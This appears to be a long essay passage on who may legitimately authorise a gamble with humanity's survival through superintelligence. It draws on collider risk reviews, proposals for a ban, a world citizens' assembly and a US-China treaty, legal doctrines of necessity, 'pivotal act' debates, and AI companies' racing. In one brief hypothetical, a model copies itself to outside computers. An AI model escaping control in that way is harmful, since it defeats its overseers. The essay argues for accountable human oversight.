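In Cambridge, residents without specialist training learned enough to question experts and set conditions. Some scientists had feared that asking them would end the research, but it did not. This outcome doesn't show that the residents judged the risk well, because a board that reached the same decision by tossing a coin would have had the same outcome.

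The case has a limit that matters for AI. The council had full authority over a building in Cambridge, a city of about 100,000 people, but a dangerous microbe would have spread to the people of Boston, over whom it had none. The council protected them when it forbade or restricted the work, but accepted a risk on their behalf when it allowed the work.

The biologists could also learn from small experiments. Researchers at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. These mice were much safer than mice exposed to the virus itself, and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. Some AI risks can be tested gradually in this way, but the risk from superintelligence cannot be if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

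### The particle colliders

In 1999 a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether RHIC, a collider being built at the Brookhaven laboratory, might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet". This hypothetical lump of matter, containing a kind of quark absent from ordinary atoms, might convert everything it touched into more of itself. He called such a disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how newspapers took up the story and how, before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. They included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments that would use the collider.

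*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay the collider. It also cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays, particles from space, many of which are as energetic as the ones in RHIC.

The Moon's survival is better evidence than humanity's survival of past gambles, because people might well have lived to see a strangelet destroy the Moon. But this evidence may not apply to RHIC, whose beams collide head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet it made would be moving fast and might break up. Three physicists at CERN therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could also produce slow strangelets. These would drift into stars and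 blow them up, and astronomers see far too few exploding stars for this to happen often. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives the resulting limit on the risk from RHIC as one in 500 million per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a gap in this argument as well. If strangelets typically lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to do anything visible, but those made at RHIC could still cause a catastrophe. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argued that ordinary scientific habits are unsuitable for assessing such a risk, though Kent did not claim that the danger was large. Researchers usually, and rightly, ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being true, but even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the error could end the world. Kent wanted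 one group of scientists to make the case for safety and another to play devil's advocate.

Kent also asked how small a risk would be small enough. The upper bound for RHIC was a one in 500 million risk of catastrophe per year. With six billion people alive in 2000, that meant up to 12 expected deaths a year. The true figure may well have been zero, but no safety regulator would approve a laboratory that could guarantee only that it would kill no more than 12 people a year. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent argues that to be consistent with government rules on radiation, the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations count for nothing. The bound for RHIC was two million times higher.

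Whether or not 10⁻¹⁵ is the right number, his advice about procedure is sensible. He thought that people should agree on an acceptable limit on the risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the outcome. But at Brookhaven, the review began when the collider was nearly finished, and the reviewers judged the risk low enough without a limit set by anyone else.

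For the LHC, CERN appointed its own safety groups, which published reports in 2003 and 2008. The groups extended the cosmic-ray argument to dense stars, which would have trapped any dangerous black holes long ago. An outside committee that advises CERN on science endorsed the later report. This review was more careful than RHIC's, but CERN still chose the reviewers.

Opponents went to court and lost every time. Walter Wagner, who had written the letter to *Scientific American*, sued over both colliders. In 2010 an American appeals court ruled that he had shown only a speculative fear about the LHC, and that the American government did not control the collider. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year, holding that a general distrust of established physics was not enough. The European Court of Human Rights had already declined to order an emergency halt.

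These rulings are easy to defend, since otherwise anyone with a frightening theory could close a laboratory. But they put the burden of proof on the person at risk. They also reveal a gap in the law. A resident of Hawaii had no court that could make an organisation of European governments justify a risk to his life, however large the risk. Someone in Peru who objected to an American AI company would be in much the same position.

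The collider physicists may deserve some indulgence because they could point to billions of years of natural experiments, including those on the Moon. No comparable record exists for superintelligence. The AI risks that people discuss are also far larger. By Kent's standard, even a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year is ten trillion times too high.

### A ban until two conditions hold

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

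Scientific consensus concerns how safe the machine is, while public buy-in concerns how much risk people will accept. Requiring both conditions means that neither scientists nor the public can authorise the gamble alone. A company with a strong safety case would still have to wait if the public opposed it, as would a popular company that had convinced only its own staff that the machine was safe.

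The ban would also delay superintelligence for as long as people disagree, which the present race does not. Forecasters who argued about AI risk for months hardly changed their minds, so consensus may take a long time. An actor who wanted to build an unverified superintelligence for a pivotal act would have to wait too, however high their estimate of the chance of doom.

People who want superintelligence soon will object that requiring "broad consensus" could let a stubborn minority of scientists veto it. They might be right, because nobody has defined the term. It could mean ninety per cent of AI researchers, or two thirds, and sceptics might reasonably ask whether to include researchers who have never studied safety. "Strong public buy-in" has the same problem, and it is also unclear which public is meant.

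The proposal also does not name anyone to decide when the conditions hold, or to punish a company that goes ahead regardless. It sets no timetable, beyond implying that it should take effect now and end when it is safe. This vagueness is probably deliberate. The organisers wanted to publicise how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short text is easier to sign than a treaty. The proposal describes what permission would require but leaves open who could give it.

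### A citizens' assembly for the world

Permission for AI could be sought from a citizens' assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), a September essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argues for one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lottery, pay them to attend, and give them time to question experts and talk before they vote. A fair worldwide lottery for 100 seats would select, on average, about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States.

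Landemore and Tang begin by asking why the race continues even though several heads of AI companies say it should slow down. They think the race resembles Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. None of them prefers the hare, and a hunter chases it only because he suspects that another is about to.

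Whether a company should slow down depends heavily on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so too. With four rivals, all of whom must slow down, it needs to be about 88% sure of each one.

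On this account, each hunter needs assurance that the others are keeping to their posts. Evaluators who can see inside the companies would provide part of that assurance. But evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who judge by limits the companies wrote, won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness whom every side can believe.

The stag hunt argument is weakest in its claim that no company prefers the hare, which here means racing, to a shared slowdown. A company that thinks the danger is slight may value a shared slowdown at 5 and racing at 6, so it will race even if it trusts its rivals completely. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on each company's own estimate of the risk, and people disagree about that estimate. Assurance that rivals will slow down can hold together a group of developers who already fear the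 danger, but the others would have to be persuaded or compelled by law.

The assembly could still say how much risk people are prepared to accept, which evaluators and governments can't easily do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very well suited to this question, because it requires judgment about a society's values and is worth answering slowly. They are a bad choice for diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could choose the kind of limit that Kent wanted, before any company asks for an exception to it.

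Past assemblies suggest that one on AI could reach a verdict within a year of getting funding. That would be quick for a question about humanity's future, but too slow to help in a crisis that lasted a week. A French convention on climate policy brought together 150 people for seven weekends over about nine months. In late 2021, a global assembly of 100 people deliberated about climate change online for 68 hours in under three months.

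An assembly of 100 people would be too small for a decision this important. Suppose that 60% of humanity would approve some gamble after studying it, and that approval requires a two-thirds majority. A randomly chosen assembly of 100 would reach that majority by luck about 9% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance falls below one in 10,000. Holding several separate assemblies would also help to detect when a persuasive speaker or a bad briefing had swayed one of them.

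The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a deeper objection to giving assemblies the power to decide. If the members change their minds as they learn, they no longer think what the rest of the public thinks, and everyone outside has to defer to them blindly. Ireland avoided this problem by leaving the final decision to voters. In 2017, 64% of its citizens' assembly favoured legalising abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66% of voters removed the constitutional ban. No global referendum exists, so for now a world assembly's approval would be advice from a well-informed sample. It would be much better evidence of what people accept than a poll, because the members would have heard the arguments. But it would not be the consent of people the lottery left out, such as the bus driver in Lima, unless they had some reason to accept the lottery.

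An assembly also has no inspectors or police to enforce its decisions. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them. Members would also find it hard to stay independent of their governments, since those from China and many other countries would have to go home afterwards. A secret ballot would give them some protection.

### An agreement led by two governments

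The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 includes the enforcement that the other proposals lack. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to halt progress towards superintelligence. They would also be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful countries could join later. The council is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

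The main rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training would be illegal. Several models available in 2025 had already used more than that, and people could go on using them.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- **Below 10²²**, anyone could train a model without asking.

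To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. To detect secret work, it would interview researchers, use intelligence agencies and protect whistleblowers.

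Scher and colleagues regret the restriction on research more than any other part of their proposal, but they include it because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a banned model with a hundredth of the computation, and so escape monitoring. A single invention can speed this up. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of progress.

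A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then any other means members had of disrupting its project. Countries outside the agreement would face much the same treatment. Scher and colleagues think this global reach is essential. They estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

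They saw no political will for the agreement in 2025, so they propose building it in stages, starting with measures that let countries show each other what they are doing. They admit that governments could misuse the monitoring to control their own citizens, although they expect the race to concentrate power far more. A hidden project might also cause a halt to fail. In that case, they write, leaders might have to weigh the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That would be the argument from pessimism again, with a government as the actor.

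The agreement seems fairly well justified as a way of stopping a gamble, since governments are entitled to close laboratories on their own territory. Using force against another country's data centre would be harder to justify, particularly if it risked a war.

The difficulty is that somebody must eventually decide it is safe to start again. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as an alignment field with years of success behind it, established agreement on which methods work, and a single project under global supervision, but they don't include public approval. Under their draft, the two governments could one day permit the building of a superintelligence on behalf of the four fifths of humanity they don't govern.

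The assembly could fill that gap. Governments would enforce the halt, but the treaty would bar them from lifting it until two conditions were met. Independent scientists, including some assigned to find fault, would have to examine the case for safety, and at least two thirds of a large world assembly would have to accept the remaining risk. The scientists and the assembly would thus apply the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The governments could still cheat, since they would control all the chips and the inspectors. But they would have to break a public promise in front of everyone whose life was at stake, which neither Roosevelt nor Truman had to do.

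The order of these steps matters more than how long they take in total. A treaty could take many years, but an assembly could choose an acceptable level of risk while governments are still negotiating. The devil's advocates could start on the safety arguments that companies have already published, rather than waiting until the machine is nearly ready, as Brookhaven's reviewers did.

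## When an emergency excuses acting without permission

On 15 January 2009, geese knocked out both engines of an airliner just after takeoff from New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had about three and a half minutes to land, and he chose the Hudson River. He did not ask his 150 passengers whether they would rather try for a runway, and few people would say he should have.

Some pessimists about AI think humanity is in much the same position. They believe that catastrophe is near, that getting permission would take years, and that doing nothing will probably kill everyone too. *AGI Ruin* adds that even if every powerful developer held back, the deadline would only be postponed unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022), who was running MIRI at the time, would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration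 to manage the arrival of AGI. He saw none, so he thought the job "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

But the pessimist may be more like a passenger than like Captain Sullenberger. Suppose both engines are running, and an engineer in row 14 hears a noise he thinks is a failing bearing. He puts the chance of a crash at 90%. The pilots listen to him and disagree, so he forces his way into the cockpit and attempts a water landing that he thinks has a 40% chance of killing everyone on board. He and Sullenberger reason in the same way from what they each believe. An account of emergencies has to explain why only Sullenberger may act on his reasoning.

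### Fires and lifeboats

When fire spread through London in 1666, the Lord Mayor hesitated to pull down the houses in its path, reportedly because he worried about who would pay to rebuild them, and most of the old city burned.

The legal defence of necessity can protect people who act without permission in an emergency. On Christmas Eve 1849, with San Francisco on fire, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to make a firebreak while its owner, Surocco, was still carrying out his goods. Surocco sued. In 1853 California's Supreme Court ruled for Geary, partly because the house would have burned anyway. It held that anyone acting in good faith could have done the same, but would have to show clearly that it was necessary.

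This is quite close to the argument from pessimism, with the fire in place of the default risk. But courts have been much less willing to accept necessity as a defence for killing. In 1884 four men from a sunken English yacht had been adrift for nearly three weeks when two of them, Dudley and Stephens, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, for food. A ship picked up the three survivors four days later. The jury found that all four would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was already very weak, would probably have died first. The judges still found Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge asked who was to judge such a necessity, and objected that the defence would leave that judgment to the people who stood to gain from the killing.

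The Crown reduced the death sentences of Dudley and Stephens, shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food, to six months in prison. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act permissible, from an excuse, which only spares a desperate person some of the blame. Dudley and Stephens got something like an excuse. Someone who plans a gamble with humanity's survival in advance needs a justification, because they can't sensibly count on being forgiven by people the gamble may kill.

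Moral philosophers discuss a broader idea, the lesser-evil justification, which permits an act that would normally violate someone's rights if it prevents a much greater harm. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. This is permissible, though he must compensate the owner for the furniture. Killing requires a far larger gain to justify it. Most people who accept such justifications would not kill one innocent person to save two, but some would do it to save thousands.

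### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer defended an exception of this kind for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He normally condemned deliberate attacks on civilians, but thought a community's leaders could order them in what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both close and of an unusual and horrible kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. The exception therefore doesn't cover defeat in an ordinary war, or a horrible danger that is still decades away. Nathan Colaner points out that the exception makes just war theory look paradoxical, since the theory then says both that nobody may ever target civilians and that a country sometimes may.

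Walzer thought Britain faced a supreme emergency in 1940 and 1941, when bombing German cities seemed to be its only way of fighting back. He thought the emergency ended long before the bombing did, so it did not justify most of the civilian deaths.

Walzer gave this permission only to people who hold public responsibility. An ordinary person whose life is in danger may attack his attackers but not innocent bystanders, however desperate he is. Even a leader who is right to order the killing does something wrong and must bear the guilt for it, which Walzer called the problem of dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts that his view shifted a good deal. In 1973 his examples included a candidate's crooked deal to win an election, but he later wrote that only the threat of "communal death" was enough.

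Philosophers disagree about whether the supreme emergency exception should exist. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends a very narrow version. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, distinguishes those who consider the protection of civilians absolute from those, like Walzer, who would override it only in extreme circumstances. Primoratz thinks no argument could justify the bombing of German cities. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that a supreme emergency needs no special rules, because people already understand when a serious violation of rights is justified.

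In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron considers whether the emergency exception has to be neutral, meaning available to an enemy too. If it does, and two AI companies each became convinced that the other's AI was about to kill everyone, both would have permission to take a desperate gamble to stop the other. This makes it dangerous to grant permission on the basis of sincere alarm alone.

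Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, imagines a small, decent country that can escape extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction. On the usual reading of Walzer's doctrine, its leaders may use them even if they kill more innocent people than they save, because leaders may put their own people first. This part of the doctrine doesn't help an actor who gambles with everyone's life, because that actor has no separate people to put first.

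Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, describes an alternative that suits the actor better. In an emergency, leaders could take greater risks with civilians' lives if they attack military targets and foresee the civilian deaths without intending them. Nobody who attempts a pivotal act means to kill everyone, so the actor can claim to be taking this kind of risk. But the risk must still be proportionate to the danger.

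### What the doctrines require

These doctrines differ in emphasis but share a set of conditions, which a fire chief who wants to demolish a house could easily meet:

1. The danger is imminent, because the fire is two doors away.
2. Demolition is the last resort, because the hoses have run dry.
3. The harm is in proportion, because losing one house will save a street.
4. The plan has a real prospect of success, because the gap will be too wide for the flames to cross.
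5. Other people could accept the evidence, because anyone outside can see the fire and feel the wind.
6. The chief is answerable afterwards, because the owner can sue and the city can dismiss her.

A pivotal act might meet the first condition, imminence, which depends on how soon the last chance to act will pass. A pessimist need not wait until a catastrophic AI is running, just as a fire chief need not wait until the house is on fire. But cities give fire chiefs their powers before there is a fire, and people who have expected an AI emergency for years have had time to settle who may act in one. The need for secrecy only partly excuses failing to do so. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, suggests that someone with a secret plan could seek guidance early by asking about several hypothetical situations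 without revealing which one is real.

Whether a gamble is the last resort depends partly on how fast governments can act. A commenter on Soares's essay noted that Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while New START, a nuclear arms treaty, took about two years. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, thought there might be only one to five years between AI matching top scientists and leaving them far behind. He thought most hopes for governance seemed to need closer to fifty. If the commenter is right about treaties, governments might have time to agree on one in five years, but not in one year.

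The alternatives are far from exhausted. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western AI companies, have asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. Saunders thinks developers should try diplomacy even if it will probably fail, because trying takes few resources compared with racing.

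A pessimist's complaint that governments have ignored the warnings is serious, but being ignored is different from having no time to ask. Once a government has examined and rejected a plan for a gamble, the actor can no longer say that there was nobody to consult. Geary did override an owner who was present, but Surocco lost property, whereas a gamble on humanity's survival puts lives at stake.

### Counting the deaths

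Saunders suggests that for a risky act to be proportionate, its benefits should be perhaps ten times its costs, to leave room for error. Suppose the default risk is 90%, and an act has an even chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes the danger. If the two risks are independent, there is a 45% chance that the act saves people who would have died, and a 5% chance that it kills people who would have lived. The ratio is nine to one, close to the one Saunders suggests.

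But this count gives no weight to killing people whom another AI would have killed later. If the actor has to answer for everyone the act kills, the comparison is 45% against 50%, and the act does more harm than good. For the good to outweigh the harm ten to one under this stricter count, the act could have no more than about an 8% chance of killing everyone. The California court used the more lenient count when it noted that Surocco's house would have burned anyway. The English judges refused to discount Parker's life in this way, even though he would probably have died first. A gamble with people's lives seems closer to Parker's case than to Surocco's, at least when nobody has asked those people which count they would prefer.

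Even the lenient count is only as reliable as the default risk it assumes. At a default risk of 50%, the ratio is one to one. Saunders adds that a tenfold margin is enough only for someone confident they won't be wrong by a factor of ten, and published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

### Whether it would work

The size of a danger is no evidence that a plan will remove it. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that such attacks could not save the world, whatever anyone thought of their morality. He reasoned that other people would replace any researcher or company, and that a ban has to be effective everywhere to work. He asked how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. Certainty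 about the diagnosis wouldn't justify the killing, because it wouldn't cure the child.

He was writing about unlawful violence by individuals, and the essay does not withdraw his 2022 case for a pivotal act, in which the actor would have a very powerful AI. But the puppy example is still a good reply to anyone who treats a high doom estimate as support for a particular plan. *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to expect such an act to fail, since the AI would have to behave well in conditions far from its training.

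Britain's wartime planners misjudged bombing, a much simpler technology than AI. In 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Henry Tizard thought the figure was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett thought six. The novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow later wrote that a postwar survey had found it was ten times too high.

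Cherwell's critics could at least check his calculations. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe by how well others can check them. Mathematical proof comes first, though he thinks it is impossible for AI. Next is a theory precise enough to calculate the risk, like the physics behind the Trinity test, and third is a safety argument that scientists broadly accept and that testing supports. "Vibes" come last, just below an argument that no outsider has examined, which is the highest rank the case for a secret pivotal act could reach. Saunders would probably have opposed even the Trinity test if the chance of doom had been one in a thousand.

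### Nobody left to answer to

An irreversible gamble with everyone's life cannot fully meet the last condition. If it fails, nobody will be left to hold the actor accountable. If it works, the actor may control an AI that no court or army can resist, and would then answer for the act only by choice. Walzer admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution as punishment for killing. An actor could likewise promise in advance to stand trial, but the public could not enforce the promise.

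This failure is not decisive by itself. If Sullenberger had crashed, he could not have answered to his passengers either. But he had answered to other people beforehand. His airline had trained him, examiners had tested him, and the passengers had boarded knowing that a captain would decide in an emergency. Although everyone lived, investigators still spent more than a year on the case and used flight simulators to test whether he could have reached a runway. If nobody will be able to hold the actor to account afterwards, other people need to check the evidence first. A secret gamble on a disputed estimate allows neither the check nor the accountability, and lacking both does seem decisive, as it is for the engineer in row 14.

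Emergencies can still excuse acts that nobody authorised. Suppose a technician at an AI company sees a model copying itself to outside computers and cuts the power to the data centre without asking her manager. She can be excused because the danger is minutes away, a mistake would only cost the company some money, the logs will show whether she was right, and the company can dismiss her if she was wrong. She meets these conditions easily because a mistake would do little harm.

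### The quarrel over planning

Planning an emergency act might do harm for years beforehand, even if the act itself met every condition when it was carried out. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, considers an AI company that plans to shut down all its rivals by force. It would have to hire people who were comfortable with attacking other companies. These employees would have little trust in outsiders and, eventually, in one another. Once they had the power, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals who heard about the plan, perhaps from former employees, would fear for their own safety and race harder.

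This could defeat the plan's purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that the default risk is 50%, and that the plan frightens rivals into cutting corners, which raises it to 60%. The company has a 30% chance of getting its AI ready in time, and if it does, the act lowers the risk to 30%. The overall risk is then 51%, slightly higher than if nobody had planned anything, even though the act would halve the 60% risk.

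Critch agreed that humanity may need an emergency means of shutting down dangerous AI, but did not want AI companies to hold it. A company with alarming results could show them to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everyone. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of a defence network against rogue AI, with many states and companies each building a separate part.

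Yudkowsky replied that this proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be, and he thought no gentler process would be enough. Other defenders of pivotal acts add that a hurdle can make one project safer but the world more dangerous, as when American regulators held up Covid-19 tests in early 2020.

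Yudkowsky is right that a network like this would need force behind it. But many governments could share control of that force and set rules for it, which matters a great deal to the people it might be used against. His own position has since moved in that direction, and by 2026 he was arguing for an international ban on superintelligence, with conventional air strikes on a rogue data centre if diplomacy failed. This would spread the process across many governments, as Critch wanted, while being explicit about the use of violence. The remaining disagreement is about how likely governments are to agree in time. A commenter on Critch's first essay noted that people tend to think other people's plans are less feasible than their own.

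### Rules for a small group

Soares thinks a small group that succeeded in a pivotal act must not go on to decide what the future looks like. It should remove the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to answer those questions. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their own morals 2,000 years ago.

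He is fairly confident that the group would give up its power. The serious alignment researchers he knows take equality and moral humility for granted, and he expects people competent enough to prevent the catastrophe to see why they should not rule. Everyone else would have to trust the character of people they have never met. The Romans had a better arrangement for emergencies. When the republic was in danger, the Senate could advise a consul to name a dictator, who held enormous power for at most six months and normally had not declared the emergency himself. The system broke down when Sulla, and later Caesar, held the office without that time limit.

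Handing over power afterwards also gives nobody a say in whether to gamble. Saunders addresses this better by telling developers to seek authority as broad and legitimate as the circumstances allow, which for a global risk ideally includes the public and other countries. Fear of leaks can justify seeking narrower authority, but only if there is a specific threat and active intelligence about it. At the very least, people with no money or power at stake should take part in the decision, because those who have spent years building something are poor judges of its dangers. Developers should also write down in advance what would make them stop racing, and should not give power to anyone others cannot hold accountable.

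He began thinking about these rules when a senior executive at OpenAI asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release a system in the company's most dangerous category. OpenAI then committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, but the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had done so.

The weak point in Saunders's rules is that the actor decides how much authority the circumstances allow, and an actor who is frightened enough will decide that they allow none. His demand for overwhelming evidence is stricter and would rule out a gamble with a 40% chance of killing everyone, no matter who approved it.

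### Kennedy's odds

Walzer would leave such decisions to people with public responsibility. President Kennedy had to make one in October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he ordered a naval blockade. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such a war could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

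During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's office gave him several things that a lone actor lacks. Americans had elected him knowing that a president might face a decision like this, and they could punish his party in the congressional elections two weeks later. Congress had just passed a resolution supporting force, if necessary, against a military threat from Cuba. Advisers argued with him for days, and the Organization of American States endorsed the blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could bargain with him because a president has the power to keep a promise.

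Being president did not make Kennedy's estimate of the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis any more reliable. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk might have been as high as one in a hundred, and neither man knew that the Soviets already had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba. The presidency also gave Kennedy no authority over the foreigners whom a war would have killed. He hid his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so voters later judged him on an incomplete account.

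Kennedy probably did not face a supreme emergency. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba barely changed the military balance. Kennedy feared that backing down would lead to a worse confrontation later, perhaps over Berlin, which is a version of the argument from pessimism.

But Kennedy did choose an act that other people could see coming and avoid. He announced the blockade on television two days before it took effect, and Soviet ships turned back. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* treats this predictability as the main difference between lawful force and other violence, because people can learn the rules and avoid being harmed. A secret pivotal act would give people no warning, so they would have no chance to avoid it.

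One commenter on the essay objected that governments have no monopoly on lawful behaviour. The commenter argued that Parliament was legitimate in taking up arms against Charles I in the 1640s more because it kept to rules the king was breaking than because of its official standing. A pessimist might claim the same legitimacy against reckless AI companies. By the pessimist's own account, those companies are breaking the rule that nobody may stake everyone's life without permission. An actor who gambles with humanity's survival would break that rule too, whereas Parliament could fight the king without breaking the rules it was defending.

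## Applying the tests to the companies building frontier AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he had thought more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views.

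Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from current models low.

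Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison understates the moral problem for AI companies, because anyone can refuse to board a plane but no one can opt out of a risk to humanity's survival.

Neither man exposed a secret. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by praising the company, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He and Hubinger agree about the danger. Coxon concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, while Hubinger stayed to work on the problem.

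### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins his defence of staying at the frontier by describing AI's benefits. In his September 2026 essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for people in that position a delay could be fatal.

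Amodei also thinks that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He fears that an authoritarian state with such a lead could make its repression permanent. Anthropic made a similar argument about its commercial rivals in February, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry.

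A careful company can also change the others. Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

So the defence is better than merely claiming that others would do the same. But it requires Anthropic to have a lot of influence over how safely its rivals work and little over how fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to set a good example encourages others to race as well as to copy its example. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are much too low and a company in second place can also set an example.

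The company could raise or lower the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals' AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if the company did not exist. The company's example cuts this to 24%, but its competition hurries rivals, which adds 4 points, and its own models carry a separate 3% risk. The total is about 30.2%, slightly worse than if the company had never existed. If the hurrying adds only 2 points, the total is about 28.2% and the company has made everyone safer. Whether the company has helped depends on small changes in effects that are very hard to measure.

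### When "it would happen without me" is a good answer

An act sometimes matters less if someone else would have done it anyway. Suppose a city has ordered the demolition of a crumbling chimney next to a school, and two firms bid for the job. The careful firm would rather not work so close to children, but it knows that the other firm cuts corners. If the careful firm takes the job and a brick still hits a pupil, it is less to blame than if the chimney could have stayed up. The city had already decided that the chimney would come down, and the other firm was ready to start that week and would have done the job worse.

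Now suppose that nobody ordered the demolition. Five firms are racing to knock the chimney down because the first to succeed keeps the valuable bricks. Each truthfully says that the other four would carry on without it. The parents would still have a complaint against all five, and the city should close the site.

The AI race is more like the second case. No public authority has decided that somebody must build a superintelligence, so a company can't say that it is only making sure a settled job goes well. Nor does the fact that another company would take its place weaken people's right not to be put at risk, just as a hired killer isn't excused because his client could have hired someone else.

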